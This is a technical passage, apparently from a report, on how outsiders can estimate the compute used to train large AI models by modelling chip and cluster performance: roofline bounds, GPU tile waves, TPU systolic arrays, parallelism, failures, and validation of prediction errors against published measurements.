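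The roofline gives an upper bound on speed, and using datasheet bandwidth makes that bound looser, because memory sustains less in practice. Williams and colleagues wrote their own test programs to measure sustained memory bandwidth. On one of their machines, an AMD Opteron X4, a standard benchmark reached 16.6 GB/s out of a nominal 21.2. If an H100 fell short by the same proportion, the 64-row multiplication would reach 16% of peak instead of 21%. The roofline also assumes that arithmetic and memory transfers overlap perfectly. With no overlap, their times add up, which would bring the square multiplication down to 82% of peak. This error never exceeds a factor of two, because the sum is at most twice the longer time.

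Poor software can reduce performance further. Williams and colleagues draw lower "ceilings" under the roof for code that lacks an optimisation. Their Opteron X2 had a peak of 17.6 billion FLOP/s. The ceiling was 8.8 billion for code with an uneven mix of additions and multiplications, and 2.2 billion if the code also failed to use the chip's parallel instructions. Developers of large AI models use heavily tuned libraries, so they should lose less performance, but an outsider cannot determine the loss from a datasheet.

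If the data fit in a cache, one can use the cache's bandwidth and count the bytes it supplies. A model with several levels of memory has one term for each level and takes the longest:

time = max(F/P, B₁/W₁, B₂/W₂, …).

### Tiles and waves on a GPU

The roofline treats a chip as one large calculator, but an H100 divides its arithmetic among 132 separate units called streaming multiprocessors. GPU software cuts the output matrix into rectangular tiles and gives each unit a tile to calculate. The tiles that run at the same time form a wave. Lee, Phanishayee and Mahajan (2024), in *Forecasting GPU Performance for Deep Learning Training and Inference*, calculate the time for a matrix multiplication from the number of waves. For an output of M by N numbers, tiles of m by n, and S units that each handle one tile at a time,

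tiles = ⌈M/m⌉ × ⌈N/n⌉,

waves = ⌈tiles/S⌉,

time = waves × time for one tile.

The brackets mean rounding up, which can make a job much slower. An H100 handles 132 tiles in one wave but needs two waves for 133. In the second wave, 131 of its 132 units are idle, so the job takes twice as long for less than 1% more work. Across the two waves, almost half of the chip's capacity is unused.

NVIDIA measured this effect on an A100, which has 108 units. An output of 2,304 by 1,536 numbers makes exactly 108 tiles of 256 by 128. With 1,544 columns instead of 1,536, the number of tiles rises to 117, and the multiplication takes roughly twice as long.

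Tiles at the edge of a matrix cause a related loss. If the output has 136 columns and each tile is 128 columns wide, the second column of tiles contains only eight columns of useful results. These tiles take as long as full ones because the units still do the arithmetic for the other 120 columns. That extra arithmetic does not count towards the model's required operations or its MFU.

Large multiplications lose much less. The square case in the roofline example makes 512 tiles of 256 by 128, which need four waves and fill 97% of the available places. An output of 8,192 by 16,384 makes 4,096 tiles and needs 32 waves. The last wave contains only four tiles, but the total loss is again 3%.

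Small multiplications may not fill the first wave. The 64-row case has an output of 64 by 4,096. Even the smallest tiles that NVIDIA lists for its standard library, 64 by 64, divide this output into only 64 tiles for 132 units. The library can create more pieces of work by splitting the long sums along K, but it then has to add up the partial results.

The model therefore needs the tile size, which the library chooses. Large tiles reuse each number more often and need less bandwidth, but small tiles are easier to divide among the units. An outsider can learn the library's choice by running the same multiplication on a rented GPU with a profiler, a tool that records what the GPU runs. Lee and colleagues obtained their tile sizes this way. If a developer writes its own matrix code with different tiles, the tile size measured on the rented GPU is only an approximation.

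### Systolic arrays on a TPU

A TPU does its matrix multiplication in a systolic array, a grid of cells that pass numbers to their neighbours every clock cycle. In a common arrangement, each cell holds one parameter. Input numbers move across the grid from left to right, and each cell multiplies the number it receives by its parameter and adds the product to a running sum that moves down the column. The finished sums come out at the bottom. The cells fetch nothing from memory between steps, which saves time and energy.

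The disadvantage is that the array takes time to fill and drain. Consider an array of 128 by 128 cells and an input matrix of M rows and 128 columns. A new input row starts at the top-left cell in each clock cycle, so the last row starts in cycle M. Its effects then have to travel 127 cells down and 127 cells across to reach the bottom-right cell. The whole multiplication takes M + 127 + 127 = M + 254 cycles, and each cell does useful work in M of them. This gives

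utilisation = M/(M + 254).

With M = 128 the utilisation is 128/382, or 34%. With M = 4,096 it is 94%.

This formula assumes that the parameters are already in the cells, the parameter matrix fills the array exactly, input data always arrive on time, and nothing else starts before the array has drained. If the chip first needs 128 cycles to load the parameters, utilisation at M = 128 falls to 25%. If it can load the next block of parameters in the background and start on it while the previous one drains, the 254 extra cycles occur only once in a series of blocks. Utilisation over ten blocks of 128 rows would then be 1,280/1,534, or 83%. Utilisation also falls when the parameter matrix does not fit the array exactly. A matrix with 130 columns, for example, needs two passes through the array, and the second uses only two of the 128 columns.

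Dang, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE-Sim TPU*, modelled an array of this size to match Google's TPU v4 and found that filling and draining dominated for matrices of 32 to 128 rows and columns. For matrices of more than about 1,000, decisions by Google's compiler became important, such as how to divide the matrices and which transfers to overlap. Their simulator counts clock cycles, which they convert into time by fitting a straight line to measurements:

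time = α × cycles + β.

Here α is the effective time per cycle and β covers fixed delays that the simulator leaves out. Both values are specific to one type of TPU. The measurements also exclude transfers from main memory, so a complete model of the chip still needs the memory term from the roofline model.

### Other operations, and fusing them

Steps such as normalising and adding barely affect an operation count, but a model of time has to include them. Adding two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 takes 17 million FLOP, which an H100 can perform in a small fraction of a microsecond. However, the chip also has to read both matrices and write a third, which takes 30 microseconds. Multiplying the same matrices requires 8,192 times as many FLOP and takes 139 microseconds. Running one operation after the other takes 169 microseconds, and the share of peak speed falls from 100% to 82%.

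Dang and colleagues cite measurements in which operations other than matrix multiplication took between 11% and 74% of the time needed to run a trained model. The share is probably lower when training a large language model, because in a layer of width d, the FLOP per token for matrix multiplication grow with d², while the data per token for the other operations grow only with d.

In tests on a TPU, the time to add two arrays of numbers was nearly proportional to their size, but it differed slightly between arrays of the same size and different shapes. Dang and colleagues therefore trained a small statistical model to predict the time from size and shape. Lee and colleagues use a simpler rule for operations their model does not cover, estimating the time by dividing the number of bytes by the memory bandwidth.

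Software can avoid much of this memory traffic by fusing operations, which means running several as a single program on the chip so that intermediate results never go to main memory. To model a fused operation, Svedas and colleagues count the FLOP of every step but only the bytes that enter or leave the whole group. If the addition is fused with the square multiplication, the chip reads three matrices and writes one. These transfers take 40 microseconds, less than the 139 microseconds of arithmetic, so in the roofline model the addition takes no extra time.

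Fusion makes the largest difference in attention. *RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2025) explains that FlashAttention, a fused version, does similar arithmetic to the straightforward one but keeps its working data in on-chip memory. An attention head is one of many comparisons that a layer makes in parallel. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each represented by 128 numbers, one head compares every token with every other and produces 67 million scores. These take up 134 megabytes, too much for the H100's 50-megabyte cache.

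The straightforward version of attention writes the scores to main memory, reads them back to turn them into weights, writes the weights, and reads those back for the final multiplication. Including the inputs and outputs, it moves about 545 megabytes, which takes 163 microseconds, while the matrix arithmetic takes 35 microseconds. FlashAttention moves about 8 megabytes in 2.5 microseconds, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the predicted time falls to 35 microseconds.

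Both versions in this example use the same number of FLOP, but their times differ by a factor of almost five. An outsider who assumes the wrong version will misjudge the time for the attention step by about that factor. Even FlashAttention takes longer than 35 microseconds in practice, partly because turning scores into weights requires an exponential for each score, which the slower ordinary units calculate.

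The last step is to add up the times for all the operations. Lee and colleagues assume that a GPU runs its operations one after another, so the sum is the chip's time for one training step, excluding communication with other chips.

### Choosing between analytical, profiling-based and simulation-based models

The formulas above form an analytical model. A profiling-based model replaces them with measurements of the same operations on the same type of chip, and a simulation-based model simulates the chip's internal behaviour step by step. The computing times in the table come from Svedas and colleagues, who compared all three types of model.

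| | Analytical | Profiling-based | Simulation-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Shape of the AI model, chip specifications | Compiled code or a recording of a run | Executable code or a list of instructions, and a detailed description of the chip |
| Access to the chip | Not needed | Needed | Not needed to run the simulation |
| Computing time for one training step of a small Llama 3 model | Under 12 seconds | About 6 minutes | About 14 minutes with a fairly simple TPU simulator |
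| Main difficulty | Omits much of what the compiler does | Applies only to the hardware and software measured | Slow, and hard to keep up to date |

More detailed simulators are far slower. Svedas and colleagues needed several hours to simulate a single large matrix multiplication with one TPU simulator. In a trial of the GPU simulator Accel-Sim, they needed a median of more than two hours for each small program. Lee and colleagues cite up to 18 hours for ResNet-50, an image model that is tiny by current standards. Each new chip also requires rewriting parts of the simulator, often without knowing how the chip works inside, because makers keep many details secret.

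Profiling captures the effects of real software, but timing a program in pieces can change the result. Svedas and colleagues cut the training step wherever the chips exchange data and timed each piece separately, so the compiler could not optimize across the cuts. They did not profile separate pieces on TPUs because Google's software for running programs on them is closed, but they could time complete training steps.

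An analytical model is the most practical starting point for an outsider. It works for any chip with published specifications, including one that nobody rents out, and it is quick enough to run for hundreds of possible workloads. If the chip can be rented, profiling can then supply the sustained memory bandwidth, the tile sizes and the actual speed of the most time-consuming operations. A detailed simulator is too slow for a whole training run, but it could help explain why one important operation is slower than expected.

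Lee and colleagues combine the analytical and profiling approaches in a way that suits chips an outsider cannot get hold of. They keep the formulas for tiles and waves, take the roofline speed as an upper limit, and multiply it by a utilisation of the form

utilisation = α − β/waves.

Utilisation rises with the number of waves because a GPU unit with more tasks available can switch to another when one has to wait for data. If α is 0.9 and β is 0.4, for example, utilisation is 50% with one wave and 85% with eight. On an H100, Lee and colleagues measured a rise from 53% to 86% of peak when they increased the number of small 32-bit multiplications in a set from 32 to 512.

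A small neural network outputs α and β for each operation. Lee and colleagues trained it on measurements from older GPUs, giving it each chip's peak speed, memory size, memory bandwidth and cache size, divided by the number of units where appropriate. These figures are usually public around the time a chip goes on sale. The network can therefore estimate utilisation on a newer GPU without measurements from that GPU, provided the new chip and its software behave much like the older ones.

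## From one accelerator to a training cluster

When thousands of chips share a training run, they also have to exchange results, wait for one another and recover from failures. Developers accept this overhead because a large model does not fit on one chip. *Scaling Infrastructure to Support Multi-Trillion Parameter LLM Training* (Isaev, McDonald and Vuduc) allows 20 bytes per parameter for the parameters and the extra values used to update them. At that rate, Llama 3.1 405B needs 8.1 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 100 H100s before they store any intermediate results.

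### How developers divide a run

In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process their own part of the batch. The backward pass gives each copy its own gradients, which measure how the error changes with each parameter. The copies then have to sum their gradients, in an operation called an all-reduce, so that they all make the same update.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe the ring method that Meta uses for it. Each of n chips cuts its gradients into n portions and passes one portion at a time to its neighbour. After n − 1 steps every chip holds the finished sum for one portion, and after another n − 1 steps every chip has all the sums. Each step moves 1/n of the data, so

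time = 2(n − 1)/n × bytes / bandwidth,

plus a short delay for each step.

Training 128 copies of a 405-billion-parameter model, each spread over 128 GPUs, takes 16,384 GPUs. Each GPU has gradients for 3.2 billion parameters, or 6.3 GB at two bytes each. Over a network link of 50 GB/s, the all-reduce takes 2 × 127/128 × 6.3/50 = 0.25 seconds. With eight copies it would take 0.22 seconds, so the number of copies has little effect on the time. If the batch contains 16 million tokens, a training step takes about six seconds at the MFU of 41% that Meta reported, and the all-reduce is equivalent to about 4% of that.

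Fully sharded training saves memory by storing only a slice of the parameters, gradients and optimizer state on each chip. Before a chip processes a layer, it collects the missing parameters from the other chips, which takes half as long as an all-reduce of the same size. If the chips discard these parameters after the forward pass, they have to collect them again for the backward pass. Summing the gradients also takes half as long as an all-reduce, because each chip needs the sums only for its own slice. With both parameter collections, the total is one and a half times the communication of ordinary data parallelism.

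In tensor parallelism, several chips share each layer. Each chip calculates part of the result, and the chips must combine these parts, in an operation called an all-reduce, before they can continue. *Efficient Fine-Grained GPU Performance Modeling for Distributed Deep Learning of LLM* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts one or two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each all-reduce carries the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. For 8,192 tokens, with 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, the lists take up 268 megabytes.

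Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues (2023), in *Rail-only*, give the bandwidth of the links inside an H100 server as 3.6 terabits per second, or 450 GB/s, three times the figure that Svedas and colleagues used. At that bandwidth, four all-reduces among eight GPUs take about 4 milliseconds, while the layer's arithmetic takes 29 milliseconds at 70% of peak speed. The all-reduces would take 13 milliseconds at 150 GB/s and 38 milliseconds over a 50 GB/s network. The last figure is longer than the arithmetic takes, which is why developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server. In the large GPT models that Wang and colleagues analysed, tensor parallelism accounted for over 75% of the data sent, but more than 99% of GPU pairs exchanged no data.

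In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a block of consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its results to the next stage. This moves relatively little data, but the later stages have nothing to do until the first results reach them. To shorten the wait, developers cut the batch into m microbatches and feed them in one after another. In the formula of Zhang and colleagues, a step with p stages lasts m + p − 1 times as long as one microbatch takes in the slowest stage, before the final gradient exchange and update. Each stage works for m of those intervals, so

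idle share = (p − 1)/(m + p − 1).

With 16 stages and 64 microbatches, the idle share is 15/79, or 19%. With 256 microbatches it falls to 6%. The formula shows one reason why larger clusters tend to be less efficient. If a developer doubles the number of copies of the model but keeps the same batch size, each copy gets 32 microbatches instead of 64, and the idle share rises to 32%. More elaborate schedules can reduce the waiting, and Meta used a custom one in its run on 98,000 GPUs, so an outsider can treat the formula only as a first estimate.

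Mixture-of-experts models allow expert parallelism, in which different chips hold different experts. Each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the experts they need, then gets the results back. For example, suppose 128 GPUs are spread over 16 servers, and each GPU has 8,192 tokens of width 8,192 that go to two experts each. In 16-bit numbers, that is 268 megabytes per GPU. If every expert receives the same number of tokens, 120/128 of this data leaves the server, which takes 5 milliseconds at 50 GB/s. Returning the results takes another 5 milliseconds, and the exchange happens in every layer that has experts. If one expert receives more tokens than the rest, its chip takes longer and the others wait.

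Large runs combine several of these methods. According to Karfakis and colleagues, Meta used eight-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and eight copies of the model for the last stage of pre-training Llama 3.1 405B. It also used context parallelism, dividing the tokens of each long text among 16 groups of chips. Multiplying the four numbers gives 16,384 GPUs.

### Overlap and congestion

Communication lowers utilisation only if the arithmetic must wait for it. Chips can send the gradients of one layer while they calculate those of the layer before it. In the schedule that Zhang and colleagues model, the backward pass hides the gradient exchange of every pipeline stage except the first, which finishes last. Communication that is not hidden is called exposed communication. The communication in tensor parallelism is harder to hide because the next calculation usually needs the combined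 result.

Overlapping communication with computation also takes some arithmetic capacity away from training. During an all-reduce, NVIDIA's communication library occupies four of an H100's 132 streaming multiprocessors, or 3%, while Meta's own version needs two.

The formulas so far assume that transfers don't share links. In the network that Salpekar and colleagues describe, the GPUs could use 2.8 times as much capacity as the connections between zones of a data centre, and between buildings, provide. If all the GPUs tried to send data across such a boundary at full speed, the all-reduce in the example would take 0.7 seconds instead of 0.25. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model within one zone or building, so that only the gradient exchange crosses the slower connections.

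A slower network may not lengthen training until the cluster reaches a certain size. Karfakis and colleagues simulated the training of Llama 3.1 405B on two networks, one with half the other's bandwidth between servers. The training time was the same up to 2,048 GPUs, but with 4,096 the slower network made it 1.64 times as long. In simulations with 96 GPUs, a single link that lost 75% of its bandwidth slowed training by up to 35% on average, depending on how the developer had divided the work. Removing the link and rerouting its traffic slowed training by at most 9%.

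### Failures, checkpoints and restarts

Most large runs are synchronous, meaning that all chips must finish a step before any starts the next. One failed GPU therefore stops the whole run. Developers regularly save the training state in a checkpoint so that they don't have to start again from the beginning. After a failure, they replace the faulty machine, restart the software, load the last checkpoint and repeat the steps completed after it.

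Let F be the average time between failures, R the time for a restart, c the time between checkpoints and w the time training stops to write one. On average, a failure comes halfway between two checkpoints, so the share of time lost is roughly

w/c + (R + c/2)/F.

More frequent checkpoints mean less repeated work but more time spent writing. The loss is smallest when c = √(2wF). Llama 3.1 405B's training run had an interruption about every 167 minutes. If we assume for illustration that writing a checkpoint stopped training for ten seconds and a restart took eight minutes, the best interval would be 7.5 minutes and the loss 9%. This is consistent with Meta's statement that useful training took up more than 90% of the time.

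Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta has since kept training running 95 to 97% of the time on about 32,000 GPUs, but they expect far worse results from the same method on 100,000. They estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a restart time of up to 10 minutes, which could leave only 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. Repeating the steps since the last checkpoint would reduce that share further. Restarts take longer on a larger cluster partly because the GPUs have to set up their connections again, which takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

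The estimate of 18 minutes is hard to reconcile with the data from the smaller cluster, where 1,000 servers had 2.3 interruptions a day. With eight GPUs per server, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 50 minutes at the same rate. If each restart took 10 minutes, the cluster would run 80% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues do not explain the difference.

They propose to let most of the cluster continue after a failure. In their test, 12 copies of a model ran on 8,192 H100s each. When one copy failed, the whole cluster stopped for about three minutes, and then the other 11 copies carried on. With a failure every 18 minutes and a repair time of 10 minutes, the effective running time is

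(8 + 7 × 11/12)/18 = 80%.

This calculation is based on one short run in which the engineers deliberately shut down a copy. Weeks of real failures could give a different result.

### Building a utilisation figure step by step

An estimator can now replace a single assumed utilisation with a product of separate factors. The values below are illustrative.

| Factor | Value | Product so far | Belongs to |
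|---|---|---|---|
| Chip efficiency on its own operations | 70% | 70% | MFU and average utilisation |
| Time left after pipeline idling (16 stages, 64 microbatches) | 81% | 57% | MFU and average utilisation |
| Time left after exposed communication | 85% | 48% | MFU and average utilisation |
| Running time | 90% | 43% | Average utilisation only |

The predicted MFU is 48% and the average utilisation is 43%. Each percentage applies to what the previous factors leave, so the 85% means exposed communication takes up 15% of the time remaining after pipeline idling. A developer's published MFU already includes the first three factors, so the estimator should multiply it only by the running time.

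The 70% assumes no recomputation. Recomputing the whole forward pass would reduce the MFU by a quarter, to 36%, and the average utilisation to 33%. The pipeline factor can matter more. With 16 microbatches instead of 64, and no recomputation, the average utilisation would be 28%.

### Testing a model of the whole cluster

Karfakis and colleagues built RAPID-LLM to predict such effects. In a 2026 revision of their paper, they compared its predictions with 124 published measurements on A100 and H100 GPUs. The user describes the AI model, text length, batch size, chips, network and how the work is divided, and doesn't need to supply a recording of a real run.

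From this description, RAPID-LLM lists all the calculations and transfers and works out which must wait for others. For each matrix multiplication, it calculates the time for every suitable tile size in a catalogue and chooses the fastest. It estimates the time for other operations mainly from their memory traffic, as in a roofline model, and checks that everything fits in memory. A network simulation then breaks each exchange into chunks, which queue whenever a link is busy. Because the layers of a language model are nearly all alike, the tool simulates one layer and reuses the result, which reduced the number of simulated network events by a factor of 129 to 145 in the A100 training cases.

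The predictions also depend on three fitted constants. The tool uses 80% of a chip's memory bandwidth, 80% of its network bandwidth, and 85% of the computing speed calculated for an H100. Karfakis and colleagues attribute the last reduction to effects that the tool doesn't model, such as chips slowing down when they get hot. They fitted the constants to 31 of the 124 cases, none of them from the sharded or mixture-of-experts tests on H100s.

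The overall mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was 10.0%. The results for training were:

| Type of training | GPUs | Predicted quantity | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 64 to 3,072 A100s | Time per batch | 9.9% |
| Fully sharded | 8 to 64 H100s | Throughput | 13.2% |
| Mixture-of-experts | 64 to 1,024 H100s | MFU | 6.7% |

The overall figure is a poor guide to large training runs, because 52 of the 124 cases are sharded runs on at most 64 GPUs and many others involve running finished models. The dense result is more relevant because it includes the largest cluster tested, 3,072 A100s. The mixture-of-experts result has the smallest error but covers only 11 cases, and the predictions assume that all experts are equally busy. In a separate test, the simulated communication times were within 8% of those from a more detailed network simulator, but agreement with another simulator is weaker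 evidence than agreement with measurements on a real network.

In every case, Karfakis and colleagues knew the AI model and how the work was divided. Their comparison with an older tool, llm-analysis, shows how much this knowledge can matter. On the dense runs, llm-analysis had an error of 68% because it included time for collecting sharded parameters, although these runs did not shard them. Correcting that assumption reduced the error to 16%.

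### Other tests, and older models

Zhang and colleagues rely more on measurements. They timed individual operations and transfers on the machines they wanted to model, trained small statistical models on the results, and combined the predictions with the pipeline formula. They then compared predicted and measured times for a training batch in five configurations on each of two supercomputers. The average error was 4.98% on Perlmutter, which has A100s, and 9.38% on Vista, which has newer GH200s. The AI models being trained had at most 20 billion parameters, and the runs used at most 128 GPUs.

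These errors are for the fastest batch measured, but an estimate of training compute requires the average batch time. On Perlmutter the two differed by less than 1%. On Vista, where each server has only one GPU and all communication uses the network, the average batch took between 5% and 108% longer than the fastest. All five predicted times for Vista were also too short. In the worst case, the average batch took 2.3 times as long as predicted, so a utilisation based on the prediction would have been more than double the true value. RAPID-LLM's 10.0% error is larger, but it may be the more useful figure for an outsider because the method doesn't need access to the machine.

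Both efforts build on earlier analytical models. *Calculon* (Isaev, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for designing AI models and computer systems together. Each estimate takes about a millisecond, so a user can compare a very large number of ways to divide a training run. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) reports that the tool's error is within 10% for models of 22 billion to one trillion parameters on Selene, a supercomputer with A100s. The original tool does not cover mixture-of-experts models, as *MLSYSIM* (2026) notes. *Scaling Intelligence* adds them and again reports errors below 10%, on 64 H100s.

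Wang and colleagues used a similar model to design a cheaper network. They compared their predictions with published hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) on clusters of up to 280 servers, or 2,240 A100s. The error was 1.8% for a model with one trillion parameters and 10.8% for one with 22 billion. They then applied their performance model to clusters of up to 65,536 H100s, which are newer chips. The largest of these clusters had 29 times as many chips as any in the comparison, and they had no measurements to check the results.

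### What the tests show about clusters of 100,000 chips

All of these tests used clusters much smaller than the largest ones. Meta's run used 98,304 GPUs, 32 times as many as the largest cluster in the RAPID-LLM tests. But the run consisted of 12 identical copies, so a performance model need not treat every GPU separately. It can predict the whole cluster's MFU if it can predict the speed of one copy and the time the gradient exchange takes. Meta measured about 450 teraFLOP/s per GPU with both 11 and 12 copies running. This supports treating the copies as repeating units, but each had 8,192 GPUs, nearly three times as many as the largest cluster tested.

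There are reasons to expect larger errors at this scale. Isaev and colleagues predicted that a model with one trillion parameters would stop gaining much speed at around 12,288 GPUs, because each GPU's share of the matrix multiplications becomes too small to run efficiently or to hide the communication time. Larger models and batches can raise this number, but an outsider would have to know their sizes. Llama 3.1 405B could be used to test predictions for 16,384 GPUs, because the published figures include the division of the work and the MFU in the final stage. Karfakis and colleagues did not include it among their 124 cases.

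The tests also don't measure running time, because they cover only training steps on working machines. On very large clusters, this could be the greater source of error. If Meta's 450 teraFLOP/s counts only useful operations, 98,304 GPUs running 80% of the time would perform 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 60 days, but only 1.0 × 10^26 running 44% of the time.

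## Testing the model on known hardware and extending it to other GPUs and TPUs

Testing a performance model on rented machines shows how far an outsider can trust it on a closed cluster. The test should resemble the real task, which usually means extrapolating to more chips than an outsider can rent, a larger AI model, and possibly newer chips.

### The test procedure

Most performance models contain a few constants that must be fitted, such as the share of its memory bandwidth that a chip sustains in practice. The tester fits them to measurements from some chips and workloads, a step called calibration, then keeps them fixed while predicting the remaining cases. Adjusting the constants after seeing the results would invalidate the test, because nobody can make such adjustments for a cluster they cannot measure.

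The measurements to hold back depend on the intended extrapolation. If a tester holds back a random fifth, the calibration data still include every type of chip, so the test only measures how well the model handles new sizes. Testing extrapolation to a new generation requires holding back all measurements from one generation, including closely related chips. For instance, the H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and differs mainly in its memory. Predicting H200 performance after calibrating on the H100 is therefore a weak test of how the model would do on NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200.

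A tester with only one type of GPU can approximate smaller ones by switching off part of it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide*, restricted an H100 with 114 streaming multiprocessors to as few as 16. They then predicted the running times of 50 small programs with Habitat, an older tool that scales times measured on one GPU to another. Its mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was 1.1% with all 114 multiprocessors, when little scaling was needed, and 42% with 16.

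In *Local Zero-Shot Latency Prediction for Low-End GPUs*, Geimer, Fiz and Stripelis (2026) used a similar restriction to predict how long a training step takes on weaker GPUs. They limited the active units and clock speed of an RTX 5090, a fast consumer GPU, to match each weaker one, and then timed the step. The MAPE was 14.21% across 60 image models and 21 target GPUs. The method cannot imitate a chip faster than any the tester can rent, but it is a cheap way to check whether a performance model responds correctly when the hardware changes.

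The tester should report errors with their sign as well as their size:

signed error = (predicted time − measured time) / measured time.

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages the sizes of the percentage errors and ignores their signs. Suppose one model predicts times that are 20% too short in every case, and another predicts times that are 20% too short in half the cases and 20% too long in the rest. Both have a MAPE of 20%. Multiplying every prediction by 1.25 would correct the first model, but no single factor would correct the second.

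### From an error in time to an error in compute

A performance model predicts time, but the outsider wants compute. The number of operations in a training step is the same whatever the prediction, so halving the predicted time doubles the inferred utilisation. If e is the signed error in time, and the chip count, duration and peak speed are exact,

inferred compute / true compute = measured time / predicted time = 1/(1 + e).

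A predicted time that is 35% too short gives 1/0.65 = 1.54, so the compute estimate is 54% too high. Errors in the other direction do less damage:

| Error in predicted time | Error in inferred compute |
|---|---|
| 50% too short | 100% too high |
| 35% too short | 54% too high |
| 20% too short | 25% too high |
| 20% too long | 17% too low |
| 35% too long | 26% too low |
| 50% too long | 33% too low |

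Because of this asymmetry, a model that predicts time without bias on average can still give biased compute estimates. If half the predicted times are 35% too short and half are 35% too long, the compute estimates are 14% too high on average.

Rearranged, the formula gives true compute as the estimate times (1 + e). The European Commission measures its 30% margin from the estimate, so a time error of up to 30% in either direction keeps the true figure within the margin, provided the other inputs are exact.

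An outsider also needs to know whether the performance model is more accurate than a guess at utilisation. If the true utilisation is between 30 and 50%, assuming 40% gives a training time that is off by at most 25%. A performance model is therefore worth using only if its error on large training runs is clearly below 25%.

### A test on several generations of GPU

Svedas and colleagues ran one of the few tests that apply the same method to several GPU generations and to TPUs. They described each training job in StableHLO, a format that different compilers can read, and used that description for every machine. Their software split the job into calculations and transfers. They estimated the calculation times with a roofline model and again by profiling, then used a network simulator to add the transfer times.

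The main GPU test used small Llama 3 models, with 0.1 to 3 billion parameters, on four A100s, H100s, H200s or B200s. The roofline estimator had a mean absolute percentage error of about 35%, and profiling was no better, at 25 to 40%. On every GPU system tested, the roofline times were too short, because a roofline is an upper bound on speed. The profiled times were too long, because profiling in pieces loses some of the compiler's optimisations.

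For larger systems, Svedas and colleagues compared their predictions with published times for training Llama 2 7B on GH200s, which combine an H100-generation GPU with a CPU. The table also shows how each error would affect a compute estimate.

| | 16 GPUs | 128 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Roofline, predicted time | 39% too short | 26% too short |
| Roofline, inferred compute | 64% too high | 35% too high |
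| Profiling, predicted time | 29% too long | 54% too long |
| Profiling, inferred compute | 22% too low | 35% too low |

All of these errors are too large for the estimates to be used uncorrected. But an outsider who could measure 16 GPUs would discover the bias there and could correct for it before predicting 128. Dividing the roofline times by 0.61 makes the 16-GPU prediction exact. The predicted time for 128 GPUs is then 21% too long (0.74/0.61 = 1.21), and the compute estimate is 18% too low. The same kind of correction would leave the profiling estimate 16% too low. Both compute estimates are within the Commission's margin, but this test covers only one AI model and an eightfold increase in the number of GPUs. Going from 128 GPUs to 16,384 is a 128-fold increase.

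Predicted speed-ups between generations were also more accurate than predicted times. A speed-up is the time on the older GPU divided by the time on the newer one, so a bias that affects both GPUs cancels out.

| Change of GPU | Roofline speed-up | Profiling speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 15% too small | 3% too small |
| H100 to H200 | 7% too large | 7% too small |
| H200 to B200 | 14% too small | 3% too large |
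| Mean absolute error | 12.0% | 4.3% |

An outsider can time a workload on an older GPU and divide by the predicted speed-up to estimate its time on a newer one. Any error in the speed-up carries over directly to the compute estimate. Extrapolating from a measured A100 to an H100 with the roofline model would give an estimate 15% too low. If the average errors applied to the same workload at every step, extrapolating to the B200 would give 0.85 × 1.07 × 0.86 = 0.78 of the true figure, or 22% too low. Profiling gives more accurate speed-ups but requires the new GPU, and an outsider who has one can just time the training step on it.

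### The peak speeds behind the 35%

The roofline results may rely on peak speeds that are too high for the newer GPUs. Svedas and colleagues list the dense 16-bit peak for the A100, 312 teraFLOP/s, but the sparse peak for the H100 and H200, 1,979. For the B200 they list 4,500. *TileSight* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives dense 16-bit peaks of 989 for the H200 and 2,382 for the B200, and reports measured speeds of 928 and 2,185. Ordinary 16-bit training therefore cannot get much beyond half the speeds that Svedas and colleagues list for the newer GPUs.

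If these values went into the calculation, the roofline model predicted about half the correct time for every operation limited by arithmetic, while its predictions for operations limited by memory were unaffected. The effect on the total depends on how much of the predicted time is arithmetic. Suppose a prediction is 35% too short. If half of the predicted time is arithmetic, using the dense peak would double that half and leave the prediction only 2.5% too short. If a tenth is arithmetic, the corrected prediction would still be 28% too short.

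The speed-ups suggest that arithmetic's true share of the running time was small. The listed peaks rise by a factor of 6.3 from the A100 to the H100, twice the real increase of 3.2. If arithmetic had taken most of the time, the predicted speed-up would have been far too large, but it was 15% too small. Memory and communication may have been the main limits, because the models were small and each batch had only one text per GPU. It's also possible that the calculation used different values from those in the table.

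A second questionable input could explain the shortfall. Svedas and colleagues list a memory bandwidth of 1.94 TB/s for the 40-gigabyte A100, but Lee and colleagues give 1.555 TB/s for that version and 1.935 TB/s for the 80-gigabyte one. For an operation limited by memory bandwidth, using the higher figure gives a speed-up from the A100 to the H100 of 1.73 times instead of 2.15, which is 20% too small. If the test machines had 80-gigabyte cards, the bandwidth is right and only the memory size is mislabelled.

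The predicted speed-up from H100 to H200 was 7% too large, which is consistent with the doubled peak speed. The two GPUs differ mainly in memory bandwidth, and a model that underestimates arithmetic time will overestimate the benefit of faster memory. Rerunning the roofline model with consistent inputs would quickly test this explanation. The 35% error applies only to this calculation, and a correctly specified roofline model could have a lower error on the same machines.

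The right inputs probably would not remove most of the error in general, judging by other tests. Lee and colleagues found an average roofline error of 31.9% for training on other GPUs, and Mo and colleagues found 33.85% for 16-bit matrix multiplications.

### The same method on a TPU

Svedas and colleagues also predicted Llama 3 training steps on a TPUv3 system with eight cores. A simple analytical model was off by 19 to 24%. COCOSSim, a much slower simulator that models the systolic arrays in more detail, was off by 27 to 38%.

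Svedas and colleagues suggest that the simulator's times were too long, which would make compute estimates 21 to 28% too low. They do not say whether the analytical model's times were too long or too short. Compute estimates would be 16 to 19% too low if the times were too long and 23 to 32% too high if they were too short, a difference that can move a result across a threshold.

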